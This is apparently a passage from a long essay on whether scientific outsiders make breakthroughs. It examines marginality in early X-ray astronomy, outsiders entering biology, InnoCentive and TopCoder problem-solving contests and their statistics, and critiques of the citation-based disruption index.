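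These measures can disagree badly, as they do in X-ray astronomy. The atmosphere blocks X-rays from space, so astronomers needed rockets to detect them. In June 1962 Riccardo Giacconi and his colleagues launched one to look for X-rays from the moon, and found a much stronger source in the direction of the constellation Scorpius. Giacconi was 30, had trained in cosmic-ray physics and worked for a private company in Massachusetts, all of which makes him marginal to astronomy. But the company's chairman was Bruno Rossi, an eminent physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had urged it to take up X-ray astronomy, and the US Air Force paid for the rocket. Giacconi's main rivals were Herbert Friedman's group at the Naval Research Laboratory, who had been measuring X-rays from the sun since 1949.

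Gieryn and Hirsh were therefore right to treat marginality as several things that need separate measures. Resources matter here as much as ideas. Hirsh's history of the field, *Glimpsing an invisible universe* (1983), covers migrants to the field and money in the same chapter. A physicist with a rocket, a detector and a military sponsor had advantages that an optical astronomer could not make up for with new ideas.

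Their test is less suited to Ben-David's question of how new specialties begin. A specialty's first 100 members might include 90 migrants from other fields, with one in ten of the migrants and one in ten of the rest making an important contribution. Migration would then have no effect on the success rate, yet the specialty would hardly exist without the migrants. Comparing the members of a successful specialty can show who did best once it was under way. Testing whether migrants are needed to start one would require comparing specialties that formed with promising ones that didn't.

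Simonton's question about size was a fair one too, because a weak correlation can go with a difference worth having. If half the scientists in a field are marginal, and 6% of them make an important discovery compared with 4% of the rest, the correlation between marginality and discovery is only about 0.05. Most readers would call that negligible, although the marginal scientists are half as likely again to succeed. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,700 scientists, far more than worked in X-ray astronomy in its early years. So a study of one small specialty could rule out a very large advantage for marginal scientists, but it would probably miss a moderate one. (The same arithmetic applies to a positive result, which in a small sample could easily be luck.)

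Later work has mostly followed Gieryn and Hirsh's advice on measurement. Jeppesen and Lakhani measured technical and social marginality separately in contests to solve posted research problems, and each predicted success independently of the other.

### How outsiders got a hearing in biology

Historians have since asked the more practical question of what the successful outsiders brought and why anyone listened to them. Dietrich and Harman address it through the life stories in their collection on biology.

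Many of the outsiders brought an analogy from earlier work. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on target-tracking machines, which could start to swing back and forth around the target. He saw a parallel in patients with brain damage whose hands shook when they reached for something. The parallel helped make feedback the central idea of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Walter Goad, a physicist who had handled huge calculations for the hydrogen bomb, treated DNA sequences as a similar data-management problem. He created GenBank, a database that became part of the foundation of bioinformatics.

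Goad only partly fits the idea of role hybridization. He carried the methods of one profession into another, and a new specialty followed, but nothing had blocked his career. The Los Alamos laboratory let its senior scientists follow their curiosity and already had an interest in biology. The lack of a chair in physiology helps explain Wundt's move, whereas Goad seems to have moved because he saw a use for his methods.

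Drew Endy, one of the founders of synthetic biology, is closer to the pattern that Ben-David and Collins described. He wanted to build living systems out of standard genetic parts, as engineers build circuits. He chose to keep thinking as an engineer rather than learn more molecular biology, and turned to electrical engineers at MIT for collaborators. Critics attacked the standard parts as an idealisation. Endy invited unhappy biologists to write to his own office, which he called the "Office of Biological Disenchantment".

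Outsiders also simplified, and biologists often resented it. The ecologist Robert MacArthur belonged to a circle who thought a model could have at most two of generality, realism and precision, and he was willing to give up precision. Ignorance sometimes helped. François Jacob might not have moved from bacteria to mice if he had known exactly how hard it would be. But the terms outsiders borrowed could mislead. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger's phrase "negative entropy", taken from the theory of heat, may have confused more biologists than it helped.

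Some of these people had more background in biology than their job titles suggest. Schrödinger was an authority on colour vision, and Wiener had studied biology before he became a mathematician.

Almost all of these scientists needed help from insiders. R. A. Fisher's statistical work helped reconcile Mendel's genetics with Darwin's theory. Leonard Darwin, one of Charles Darwin's sons, helped him publish a major paper after a rejection and arranged a monthly stipend for him. George Price walked into University College London without an appointment, carrying an equation about natural selection, and had an honorary post within the hour. But University College was a world centre of genetics, with people who could recognise the equation's value.

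Collaboration seems to have mattered even more than patronage. Wiener worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. John von Neumann, an even more celebrated mathematician, worked on self-reproduction largely alone. When the geneticist Joshua Lederberg asked him how his model's parts corresponded to those of a cell, von Neumann had no satisfactory answer, because he had not designed the model around real cells. This compares only two people, but it suggests that a brilliant outside idea can fail to interest a field's members when its author hasn't worked closely with them.

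There are exceptions on both sides. Félix d'Herelle left school at 17 and worked in several countries with almost no patronage, yet he was one of the discoverers of the viruses that infect bacteria. Nicolas Rashevsky, who wanted to put biology on a mathematical footing, had a powerful supporter in Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation. But the University of Chicago moved him back and forth between departments because biologists found his work too mathematical and mathematicians found it too biological. He ended up founding his own journal.

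David Hull, a philosopher who worked on the classification of species, is the collection's clearest case of an outsider who had little effect on biology. He knew both philosophy and biology well and had good contacts among biologists. Dietrich and Harman chose most of their other subjects for having made a difference. Rashevsky and Hull are useful comparisons because they had some of the same advantages and got much less from them. A collection of a few dozen outsiders who tried to enter biology and failed, with the same details about who supported them, would be even more useful.

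## Do outsiders solve problems that insiders cannot?

Sometimes they do, at least when somebody has defined the problem well enough to recognise a solution. Between 2001 and 2005, 26 companies posted 166 research problems on a website. The companies' own scientists had failed to solve most of them, and strangers solved 49 of the 166. It is much less clear that the strangers succeeded because they came from other fields. The best-known study of the website found a small advantage for people whose expertise was far from the problem, but a later one found none on average.

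Contests are still better evidence than biographies because the organisers know who lost, so researchers can compare the winners with everyone else who entered. Nobody can make that comparison for the outsiders who tried to get into biology.

### How broadcast search works

A firm that wants outside help usually chooses an expert and hires them. In broadcast search, it publishes the problem and lets anyone submit a solution, so it doesn't have to guess in advance who can solve it. This is most useful when the right person works in a field that nobody at the firm would think to consult.

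The website was InnoCentive, which grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly and opened in 2001. Its staff helped each firm write a two- or three-page description of its problem, with a deadline, a prize and the criteria for a solution. By the end of the period more than 80,000 people had registered, and InnoCentive emailed them new problems every week. Anyone who wanted the full description had to accept terms on confidentiality and patents. Entrants worked separately and did not know who else was competing. The firm's scientists judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, and they could reject them all. The average prize was about $30,000.

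Jeppesen and Lakhani counted 14,659 people who opened at least one problem's full description and 993 who submitted a solution. The firms gave 75 awards to 59 people. On average, 241 people opened each problem and 10 submitted a solution.

Success varied a great deal by subject. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier draft of the same research, reports that solvers solved 22 of the 71 problems in chemical synthesis and 5 of the 7 in biology, but only 1 of the 16 in analytical chemistry and none of the 11 in biochemistry. The overall success rate of 29.5% therefore depends heavily on which problems the firms posted.

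If the hours that entrants reported are typical, the roughly 1,640 submissions behind that rate took about 1,200 hours for each problem solved. That is seven months of one person's full-time work, and the firms paid for very little of it.

### Why a different description can make a problem easy

Jeppesen and Lakhani explain the outsiders' successes by arguing that people trained in different fields tend to differ in both their perspectives (ways of representing a problem) and their heuristics (rules for searching for the answer).

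The choice between x and y axes and polar coordinates shows how much perspective can matter. On x and y axes, a circle of radius 1 is x² + y² = 1. In polar coordinates, where r is the distance from the centre and θ is the angle in radians, it is r = 1. Suppose the problem is to find where the spiral r = θ, which moves outward as it turns, first crosses this circle. In polar coordinates, r is 1 at the crossing, so θ is also 1. On x and y axes, the solver has to find an x and a y that satisfy both x² + y² = 1 and √(x² + y²) = arctan(y/x), which makes the answer much harder to see.

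The perspective also affects how well a heuristic works. Suppose that a design is good only if it lies close to that circle, and that designs on the circle get slowly better towards one best point. Two engineers each change one variable at a time and keep any improvement. The first adjusts x or y. Almost every step takes her off the circle and makes the design worse, so she concludes that she has already found the best one. The second adjusts the angle, stays on the circle and reaches the best point.

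A different perspective is usually useless. Most problems have nothing to do with circles, for example, and using polar coordinates makes them harder. Jeppesen and Lakhani accept this, and argue that an outsider has to be both different and relevant, that any one person is unlikely to succeed, and that a firm gains by letting many people try and keeping only the best result.

They draw partly on a simulation by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. It places 2,000 points in a ring and gives each a random value. Each searcher has three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11, and moves ahead by one of them whenever that leads to a higher value. In a team, each member starts where the last got stuck. Teams of ten randomly chosen searchers tended to beat teams of the ten best searchers, because the best had similar step sizes and got stuck in the same places. *[Re] Groups of diverse problem-solvers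 outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers* (2022) is a replication whose full title adds "most of the time".

The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but expertise has almost no role in it. The values are random, so a searcher who knows one part of the ring cannot predict the next. Real fields have patterns that people spend years learning. The simulation also models teams that share their progress, whereas InnoCentive's entrants worked alone.

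### How large was the advantage of distance?

InnoCentive did not record how far each entrant's expertise was from the problem, so Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed all 993 people who had submitted a solution. They got 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it).

Comparing winners with losers among contest entrants could be misleading, because people choose whether to enter. Suppose chemists enter a chemistry contest whenever they have a reasonable idea, while physicists enter only when they have a brilliant one. The physicists who enter will win more often, even if physicists as a group have no better ideas about chemistry.

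Jeppesen and Lakhani used a two-stage model to reduce this problem. The first stage estimates how likely each of the 12,786 people who had opened a problem was to submit. It uses the size of the prize, whether the firm wanted laboratory proof, whether the problem matched the person's declared interests, how many problems the person had opened before, and the person's sex and ethnicity as guessed from their name. The second stage estimates who won, using distance, sex, familiarity with similar problems, hours of work, and the number and match of declared interests. Unmeasured qualities that lead someone to submit may also affect their chance of winning, so the model estimates this connection and adjusts the second stage for it.

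The adjustment can't fix the problem in the physicists example, though, because the first stage has no measure of distance. Only the 320 people who submitted and answered the survey rated distance. The first stage also treats the other 673 people who submitted as if they had not.

Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each step outward on the scale increased the odds of winning by 3.3%, with a standard error of 1.7%, which is significant at the 10% level but just misses the 5% level. The increase seems to be in percentage points of probability rather than odds, because their published coefficients and averages give a typical solver a 58% chance of winning, and one more step adds about 3.3 points. The 58% is the model's estimate for similar people before it accounts for who chose to submit. It is hard to believe that more than half of them would have won, when only 6% of the people who submitted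 did. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

The raw figures suggest a smaller effect. Among the 320 respondents, the correlation between distance and winning was 0.088, or about a 1.6 percentage point higher chance of winning per step of distance. A correlation at least that large would arise by luck more than one time in ten. It also implies that winners rated their distance at about 3.3 on average and the others at about 2.8, so a typical winner was working inside the boundary of her own field. Lakhani and colleagues describe successful solvers as working at the boundary of their fields or outside them, which fits some of the winners but not the average one. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out the entries by teams, the estimate fell slightly and the chance of a result that strong by luck rose from 5% to 11%.

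Jeppesen and Lakhani add that, because the firm had already failed to solve these problems, the judges may have preferred solutions that looked unlike its own attempts. They expect any benefit of being an outsider to become a disadvantage when the solver's expertise is very far from the problem. Their data would not show this, because people who felt they had no chance of solving a problem did not enter.

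### Did women do better because they were outsiders?

Jeppesen and Lakhani's second result looks much stronger. They used being a woman as a proxy for social marginality, and in their model women were 23.4 percentage points more likely to win, a difference significant at the 1% level.

But the gap was far smaller among everyone who submitted. Nine of the 113 women won (8.0%), and so did 50 of the 880 men (5.7%). If women had won at the overall rate, about seven would have won. The gap was larger among survey respondents, where 7 of 32 women (22%) and 32 of 288 men (11%) won, but it depends on a handful of people. The rest of the 23.4 points comes from the model's adjustments.

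Even if the gap is real, marginality may not explain it. Women were less likely than men to submit after opening a problem, so those who did may have been unusually confident in their solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani also suggest that talented women had fewer good jobs and so had more reason to enter. The contests would then be a useful way for firms to find neglected ability, even if outsiders don't think differently.

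### What kind of outsider won?

Popular accounts of InnoCentive tend to leave out how educated the solvers were. About 65% of the respondents had PhDs and another 19% had other advanced degrees, so few of them resembled the amateurs in stories about drapers and clockmakers.

Of the winners, 72.5% said that their solution was partly or wholly based on existing work. Lakhani and colleagues report that 55% used their own earlier work and 60% used other people's. Losers gave similar answers, so using existing work didn't distinguish the two groups. But the answers do suggest that the contests often introduced a firm to an existing method it didn't know about.

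In the case that Jeppesen and Lakhani describe most fully, a firm found an abnormality during drug research that top toxicologists inside and outside the company could not explain. A scientist with a PhD in protein crystallography solved the problem within weeks, using methods common in her field. In another contest, an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist all won prizes for the same problem about a food-grade polymer. Each used an approach familiar in their own line of work.

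Winners also worked longer, reporting an average of 112 hours against 33 for the others. The longest time anyone reported was 1,440 hours, which probably inflates the winners' average. The draft gives averages of 74 and 36 hours, so winners spent at least twice as long on either set of numbers. But people may put in more hours because they can see that their idea is working.

Solvers with fewer declared scientific interests did slightly better, though the evidence for this is weak. Lakhani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared problems instead of people. A problem was more likely to get solved if its entrants had many different interests between them, but less likely if each entrant had many interests. After accounting for these interests, they found that the number of entries made no clear difference. The best crowd therefore seems to have been a varied group of specialists.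 However, approachable problems may attract people from more fields, so the variety could be a sign of an easier problem.

### When does distance help?

Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, again asked InnoCentive contestants the same 1-to-7 question. They wrote to 3,005 people who had entered contests between December 2009 and May 2012, and analysed 230 whose contests had produced a winner. Distance alone made no difference, with an odds ratio of 0.99 for each step on the scale, where 1 means no effect.

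This does not directly contradict the earlier study. The 95% confidence interval, 0.76 to 1.29, includes the ratio of roughly 1.25 per step implied by the draft by Lakhani and colleagues. If there is a small real advantage, two samples of this size could easily give estimates on either side of it.

Acar and van den Ende mainly studied how people had worked, asking how many hours each person had spent and whether they had drawn on one area of knowledge or many. Among people who had worked long hours, those further from the problem were more likely to win if they had focused on few areas, but those closest to it did better if they had searched widely. Distance hardly mattered for people who had spent little time.

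Their explanation is that insiders and outsiders have different weaknesses. An insider's first idea tends to block others, as psychologists have shown with chess players, so looking in other fields helps her get past it. An outsider already has an unusual starting point but lacks knowledge of the problem, and she won't get it by spreading her attention over more fields.

This is plausible, and it fits the crystallographer who applied one method she knew well. But the result comes from an interaction between three self-reported measures in about 220 people, and such findings often fail to replicate. It is also a correlation. Someone who has found a good idea may stop searching and concentrate on it, so the idea could cause the focus rather than the reverse.

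Velayati, Gurca and colleagues combined 17 qualitative case studies in *Crowdsourcing Effectiveness at a Problem Level* and found that success depended critically on how close the solvers' knowledge or background was to what the problem required. They therefore argue against treating crowdsourcing as "fishing" in a large and varied crowd. Case studies can't give the size of an effect, but these are evidence against the idea that any stranger will do. By this standard, the crystallographer was close to what the solution needed, though distant from the department the problem came from.

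### Comparing the same people as insiders and outsiders

One difficulty with all the InnoCentive studies is that people chose their own problems. Franke, Poetz and Schreier avoided this in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation* (2014) by running an experiment with 71 roofers, 71 carpenters and 71 inline skaters. People in all three groups often don't wear their safety equipment because it is uncomfortable. Roofers' belts dig into them, carpenters sweat under their masks, and skaters' kneepads restrict movement.

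Each of the 213 participants suggested one improvement to each of the three products, in random order, with five minutes per product. Everyone was therefore an insider on one problem and an outsider on two, so any difference between insiders' and outsiders' ideas could not be due to outsiders being cleverer. Eight experts rated the 639 ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing whose they were.

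Outsiders' ideas were slightly more novel than insiders', by 0.19 standard deviations, and slightly less useful, by 0.22. In a random pairing of an outsider's idea with an insider's, the outsider's would be more novel about 55% of the time, and the insider's would be more useful about 56% of the time. Both gaps were larger when the fields were further apart. Carpenters and roofers are fairly similar, and their ideas for each other were closer to insiders' ideas than were the ideas they gave skaters or got from them.

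A firm develops only the best ideas, so the top of the range may matter more than the average. Franke and colleagues therefore compared ideas at different points in the range. Outsiders had almost no advantage among the less novel ideas (0.03 standard deviations at the 25th percentile), but a larger one among the most novel (0.41 at the 85th percentile and 0.34 at the 95th).

The very unusual ideas may not have been good, since nobody built and tested them. Giving a five-minute answer over the telephone is also very different from solving a scientific problem. An outsider with a month to learn about roofing might have closed the gap in usefulness, or might have started to think like a roofer and lost the gain in novelty. The experiment does isolate a trade-off between novelty and usefulness that InnoCentive's prizes conceal, because a firm that pays only for solutions that work doesn't have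 to count the novel ideas that fail.

### Programmers on a biology problem

The most impressive result for outsiders comes from a contest in computational biology. Immune cells make antibody genes by joining short segments of DNA, adding, losing and changing letters in the process. To analyze a sample, researchers have to work out which segments went into each of about 100,000 sequences. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-week contest on this problem, held on the programming competition website TopCoder with a prize pool of $6,000.

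Of the 733 people who took part, 122 submitted code. None was a computational biologist in a university or industry, and only five worked in research and development or the life sciences. They spent an average of 22 hours each.

Thirty of the 122 entries were more accurate than MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health that identified 72% of the segments correctly. Sixteen were more accurate than a specialised program by one of the researchers, which identified 77%. Eight reached 80%, close to the maximum the data allowed. The gains in speed were much larger. On a million sequences, MegaBLAST took 15,623 seconds, the specialised program 2,845, and the three fastest entries 16.

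The contest included no biologists to compare with the programmers. MegaBLAST is a general tool, not a specialist's best attempt at this task, and a single team wrote the researcher's program. So the contest shows that outsiders beat the existing software, but not that they would beat insiders who spent 2,700 hours trying to make the software faster.

The preparation may be the most instructive part. The organisers, who included an expert on antibody sequencing, rewrote the problem without any biology. Each sequence became a string of letters, made by joining one piece from each of three lists and then corrupting the result. Contestants had to find the three pieces. The organisers also built test data and a scoring formula that rewarded accuracy and speed. They warn that the test data must be built carefully, because contestants will exploit any accidental pattern in it.

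The contestants were outsiders to immunology but experts in processing strings of text quickly. Once the organisers had rewritten the problem, it was in a field the contestants knew, and they would probably have given the new version a 1 on Jeppesen and Lakhani's scale. Technical marginality therefore depends partly on how the problem is described. Here insiders found the description that made the problem easy for outsiders, whereas the crystallographer had to see the connection herself.

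Later contests have had similar results. *Advancing Computational Biology and Bioinformatics Research Through Open Innovation Competitions* (2019) describes three that improved on established algorithms for grouping antibodies, estimating missing data on gene activity, and searching a database of cells' responses to drugs. The researchers picked these examples to show the method's promise, so we can learn little from them about how often such contests fail.

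### Problems that have no test

All of these contests needed someone who could recognise a solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani consider a clear problem statement and a criterion for success essential to this approach. The Longitude Act of 1714 had both, since it offered different rewards for methods accurate to within one degree, two-thirds of a degree and half a degree.

The distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. A well-structured problem has a known starting point and known criteria for an answer, while an ill-structured problem lacks one or both. Experts often can't divide an ill-structured problem into parts because they don't know how the parts affect one another. Simon thought that most real problems begin ill-structured and become nearly well-structured as people formalise them. The firms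 had done much of this formalising before they posted anything.

Without a way to test proposals, a contest's main strength, its many entrants, becomes a weakness. Suppose that 100 people propose solutions and 2 of the proposals work. A test that passes both, and wrongly passes 5% of the others, leaves the firm with about 7 candidates to examine. If the firm has only its scientists' opinions, and they wrongly approve 30% of the bad proposals, it will have about 31 candidates and no good way to find the 2 that work. Another 100 entrants would improve the firm's chances if it had the test, but would otherwise mostly add to the proposals it has to read. The lower usefulness of outsiders' ideas in Franke and colleagues' experiment would be a real disadvantage without a test, because nothing would filter out the bad ideas.

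A solution can be tested without a numerical score. The firm with the toxicology puzzle had no scoring formula, but its scientists could evidently recognize a good explanation. The important condition is that checking an answer is much easier than finding it, which isn't true in some fields. People who disagree about what the problem is will also disagree about whether somebody has solved it.

Outsiders might be able to help earlier, by redefining the problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest this in their conclusion, noting that two-thirds of the posted problems stayed unsolved and that some of the firms may have divided up or described their problems badly. But their data can't test the idea, because the firms fixed the definition of each problem before posting it.

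## Does the disruption index measure breakthroughs?

The disruption index only partly measures breakthroughs. Recognised breakthroughs tend to score higher than ordinary papers, but many papers that nobody would call breakthroughs also do, and some Nobel Prize-winning papers have strongly negative scores.

InnoCentive's firms could judge each entry themselves. Researchers comparing newcomers with established scientists across millions of papers can't judge every paper, so many of them use the disruption index, which a computer can calculate from citations alone. Recent studies of ageing scientists and of fresh teams (teams whose members have not published together before) both depend on it.

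### How the index works

To calculate a paper's score, a researcher looks at the papers that came after it and counts three groups:

- Ni: later papers that cite the paper but none of its references;
- Nj: later papers that cite both the paper and at least one of its references;
- Nk: later papers that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The disruption index is then

D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

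and runs from -1 to 1. If later researchers cite a paper without the work it built on, the paper may have replaced that work. If they cite the two together, it probably extended it, and the literature calls such a paper "developing" or "consolidating".

Suppose paper P cites two earlier papers, A and B. Of ten later papers, five cite only P (Ni = 5), two cite both P and A (Nj = 2), and three cite only A or only B (Nk = 3). D is then (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. If another twelve papers cite only A, Nk rises to 15 and D falls to 3/22, about 0.14, although the citations to P haven't changed.

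Extra citations to A make a disruptive paper look less disruptive, which may seem reasonable because A is evidently still in use, but they also make a developing paper look less developing. Suppose that two papers cite only P and five cite both P and A, so that D starts at -0.3. The same twelve papers raise it to -0.14. In their literature review, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, Leibel and Bornmann (2023) treat this inconsistency as a serious threat to the index's validity.

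Nk also explains why most scores are close to zero. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) found that a typical paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. The median score is about -0.0001, and only 38% of papers score above zero. Lin, Li and Wu conclude that the index mostly measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, and so measures relative innovation.

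A paper's score therefore depends on how famous its predecessor was. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. It has 6,311 citations, while its most-cited reference, a rival model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, has 118. The 1983 paper that introduced simulated annealing, a popular method for solving optimisation problems, scores 0.29. It built on a 1953 paper that has nearly the same number of citations. Experts named both the DNA paper and the annealing paper as breakthroughs.

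### The case for the index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith created the disruption index in 2017 to study patents. Citation counts measured how much people used an invention, but not whether it strengthened existing technology or made it obsolete. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) then applied the index to scientific papers.

Two well-known physics papers with similar citation counts have very different disruption scores. One, from 1987, introduced a model of how complex systems organise themselves. It scores 0.86 because most later papers cite it without citing its references. The other, from 1995, reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Satyendra Nath Bose and Albert Einstein had predicted in the 1920s. It scores -0.58 because later papers almost always cite it along with Bose, Einstein and other predecessors.

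Wu and his colleagues also checked the index against 877 papers that had won their authors a Nobel Prize. These averaged 0.10, a score in the top 2% of all papers. Review articles, which summarise other people's work, had a slightly negative average, while the articles they reviewed had a slightly positive one. 20 scholars from different fields nominated papers that had either disrupted or developed their subjects. The 104 disruptive nominations averaged 0.215 and the 86 developing ones averaged -0.011. Lin and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen disruptive nomination would outscore a randomly chosen developing one 83% of the time.

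This is evidence that the index tracks what experts mean by disruption. But the survey was small, and the researchers had shown the scholars the two physics papers as examples of each type, which may have steered them towards similar papers. The scholars also sorted notable papers into two kinds, rather than picking out breakthroughs from ordinary papers.

Although Nobel-winning papers tend to have high scores, they are a tiny share of the papers that do. Wu and colleagues scored about 26 million papers, so the top 2% contains about 520,000. Even if all 877 Nobel papers were among them, they would make up fewer than one in 500. Many of the others may be important too, but the Nobel result isn't evidence that they are.

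### How ordinary papers get high scores

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can get a high score from very few citations. Suppose only three later papers cite a paper or any of its references. Two cite the paper but none of its references, and one cites the paper and at least one of its references, so D is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. That is more than three times the average for Nobel-winning papers and would put the paper in roughly the top 1% of all papers.

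A group can look disruptive simply because few people cite its work. Researchers can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of citations, or by reporting citations and disruption separately. Leibel and Bornmann describe a version of the second approach that calls a paper "revolutionary" only if it scores high on both.

Larrègue and Gingras's country figures may be an example. They come from a reanalysis of data from a 2026 study of ageing and innovation that contrasted younger scientific workforces, such as those of China and India, with older ones in the United States and the United Kingdom. Iraq had the largest share of papers with a positive disruption score, at 57.5%, followed by Nigeria at 56%. India had 34.3% and China 26.9%. Age can't explain the gap between Iraq and China, because the average career age was between five and six years in both.

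Larrègue and Gingras consider three explanations. Iraqi and Nigerian scientists may really make breakthroughs at very high rates, though Larrègue and Gingras assume nobody believes this. The index may reflect citation habits unrelated to a paper's ideas. Or scientists in these countries may be replacing internationally known references with local ones. The ten countries with the highest shares of disruptive papers averaged 1,836 papers, compared with 27,196 for the ten with the lowest, although across all countries output and disruption were only weakly correlated (-0.21).

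Low citation counts could explain part of the pattern. In Lin, Li and Wu's data, about 60% of the papers that cite a typical paper also cite one of its references. If every citing paper has that same 60% chance of doing so, a paper with one citation has a 40% chance of a positive score, while a paper with 20 citations has about a 13% chance. The country figures are therefore strong evidence against treating every paper with a positive score as disruptive, but weaker evidence against studies that look only at well-cited papers with very high scores.

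Missing data can raise scores too. If a database lists no references for a paper, Nj and Nk are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that 8.9 million of the 39.9 million papers in a database scored 1, and that 97% of those 8.9 million had no recorded references. They looked up a random 100 of the papers without recorded references, and 93 did have references.

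These records affected a well-known 2023 result, in which Michael Park and colleagues reported that science had become steadily less disruptive since the Second World War. A fault in their plotting software left the papers that scored 1 off a chart, but they still counted in the averages. As databases improved, fewer papers lacked references and the average score fell. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared. Lin, Li and Wu reply that the database Holst and colleagues used for part of their work included book chapters and similar items, which often have no references. They add that Park's group has since found the decline after excluding such records. Whoever is right about the trend, a record without references should have no score.

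Leaving out those records doesn't solve the whole problem, because a database may also list only some of a paper's references. If it omits A from P's list in the first example, the two papers that cite P and A now seem to cite P alone, and the two that cite only A are no longer counted. Ni becomes 7, Nj 0 and Nk 1, so D rises from 0.3 to 0.88. OpenAlex, the database behind the country figures, leaves out references to works it doesn't contain. These gaps could inflate the scores of papers that cite many local journals, and of newcomers whose original field the database covers badly.

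### Do long reference lists lower the score?

The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that a later paper cites something on it. Huang and Xie (*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, 2026) found that the average disruption score falls steeply as lists grow to about 30 references and then stays near zero. Large teams cite more works, and Huang and Xie argue that this is why Wu and colleagues found small teams more disruptive. When they deleted references at random until large and small teams' papers had lists of similar length, the larger teams scored higher.

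Huang and Xie also used six lists of recognised breakthroughs to test whether the index could tell them from other papers. A randomly chosen Nobel paper outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For computer science papers that won "test of time" awards, the figure was 55%. For *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, it was 26%, so the index usually ranked the breakthrough below the ordinary paper.

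They proposed an alternative that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. It picked out the breakthroughs 94% to 98% of the time. But *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) shows that this measure has its own bias. A reference can produce a negative score only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. Even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the newer paper, the score against that reference is 0.8. The measure may therefore do well partly because prize-winning papers have far more citations than most of their references.

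Lin and his co-authors accept that some major work has a negative score on the original index, including 107 (21%) of the 511 Nobel papers they examined. They argue that the size of the score, in either direction, helps to identify major work, while the sign shows whether it displaced or developed earlier ideas. Ignoring the sign improved the index's success at picking out Nobel papers from 78% to 89%. They also dispute the effect of reference lists, because they found no consistent trend among 9.4 million articles when they compared teams of the same size. Huang and Xie, however, found the steep fall within each team size. Both groups used OpenAlex but selected different papers, which may explain the conflict.

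Until researchers resolve whether the disruption index measures breakthroughs, a study that compares newcomers with established scientists should at least compare papers with similar numbers of references and allow enough time for citations to accumulate. Lin, Li and Wu report that large teams look more disruptive than small ones over five years of citations, but that the pattern reverses after about ten.

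Leibel and Bornmann found inconclusive evidence on whether the index agrees with other measures of originality. Some variants do better, especially one that counts a later paper in Nj only if it cites at least five of the original paper's references. Leibel and Bornmann advise against using any version to evaluate research yet. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes a more basic problem, which is that the index treats citations as evidence of how ideas are related, and many citations aren't. An author may cite a paper out of courtesy, or leave out a famous source because everyone knows it.

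### Novel papers are usually less disruptive

Disruption depends on what later authors cite, whereas novelty in citation studies depends on what the paper itself cites. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) compared the two across 41 million papers. It measured novelty by calculating how often other papers cited each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, relative to chance. A paper counted as novel if its most unusual pairs were very unusual.

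Novelty and disruption were negatively correlated in every broad area of research, period and team size. Li and colleagues explain this with an imaginary cross between a microwave and a television, which would be novel but wouldn't replace either appliance. A disruptive idea replaces an older one by doing the same job better. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, for instance, cited standard works of mathematics and logic, so it counts as very conventional on their novelty measure, but it scores 0.71 for disruption.

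Li and colleagues also compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the journal article that followed. When the later version cited more unusual combinations, its disruption score tended to be lower. This can't be merely because novel and disruptive papers come from different kinds of scientist, but longer reference lists could still play a part. In their example, the list grew from 11 references to 47. Their second measure of novelty, the greatest distance between any two fields that a paper cites, has the same problem, since adding references can raise it but never lower it.

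The relationship between novelty and disruption also depends on the kind of novelty. Leibel and Bornmann describe a study of highly cited papers in which new methods were associated with higher disruption scores and new theories with lower ones. In another study, which asked researchers to rate their own papers, theoretical originality was associated with higher scores, and methodological originality had no clear association.

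Calling both novelty and disruption "originality" can therefore mislead. An outsider who brings in another field's methods, as Wilhelm Wundt did, will probably score well on novelty. Kuhn's newcomer, who replaces a field's central idea, should score well on disruption. Evidence that newcomers do one isn't evidence that they do the other, and in a combined score, a loss on one measure could offset a gain on the other.

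### What a high average score shows

Researchers can compare papers by newcomers and established scientists from the same field and year, with similar citation counts and complete reference lists of similar length. If the newcomers' papers have a higher average disruption score, later authors are more likely to cite them without also citing the earlier work those papers built on. A reasonable explanation is that the newcomers' ideas displaced older ones, though citation habits could still produce some of the difference.

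The average disruption score doesn't show that newcomers make more breakthroughs. If one paper in a group of 100 scores 0.9 and the rest score 0, the group averages 0.009, which is lower than the average of a group in which every paper scores 0.01 and none is outstanding. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out, so a group with many major papers could average zero. To find out who makes breakthroughs, a researcher would have to look at the papers with extreme scores and check them against something other than citations, such as the judgement of experts who don't know who wrote them.

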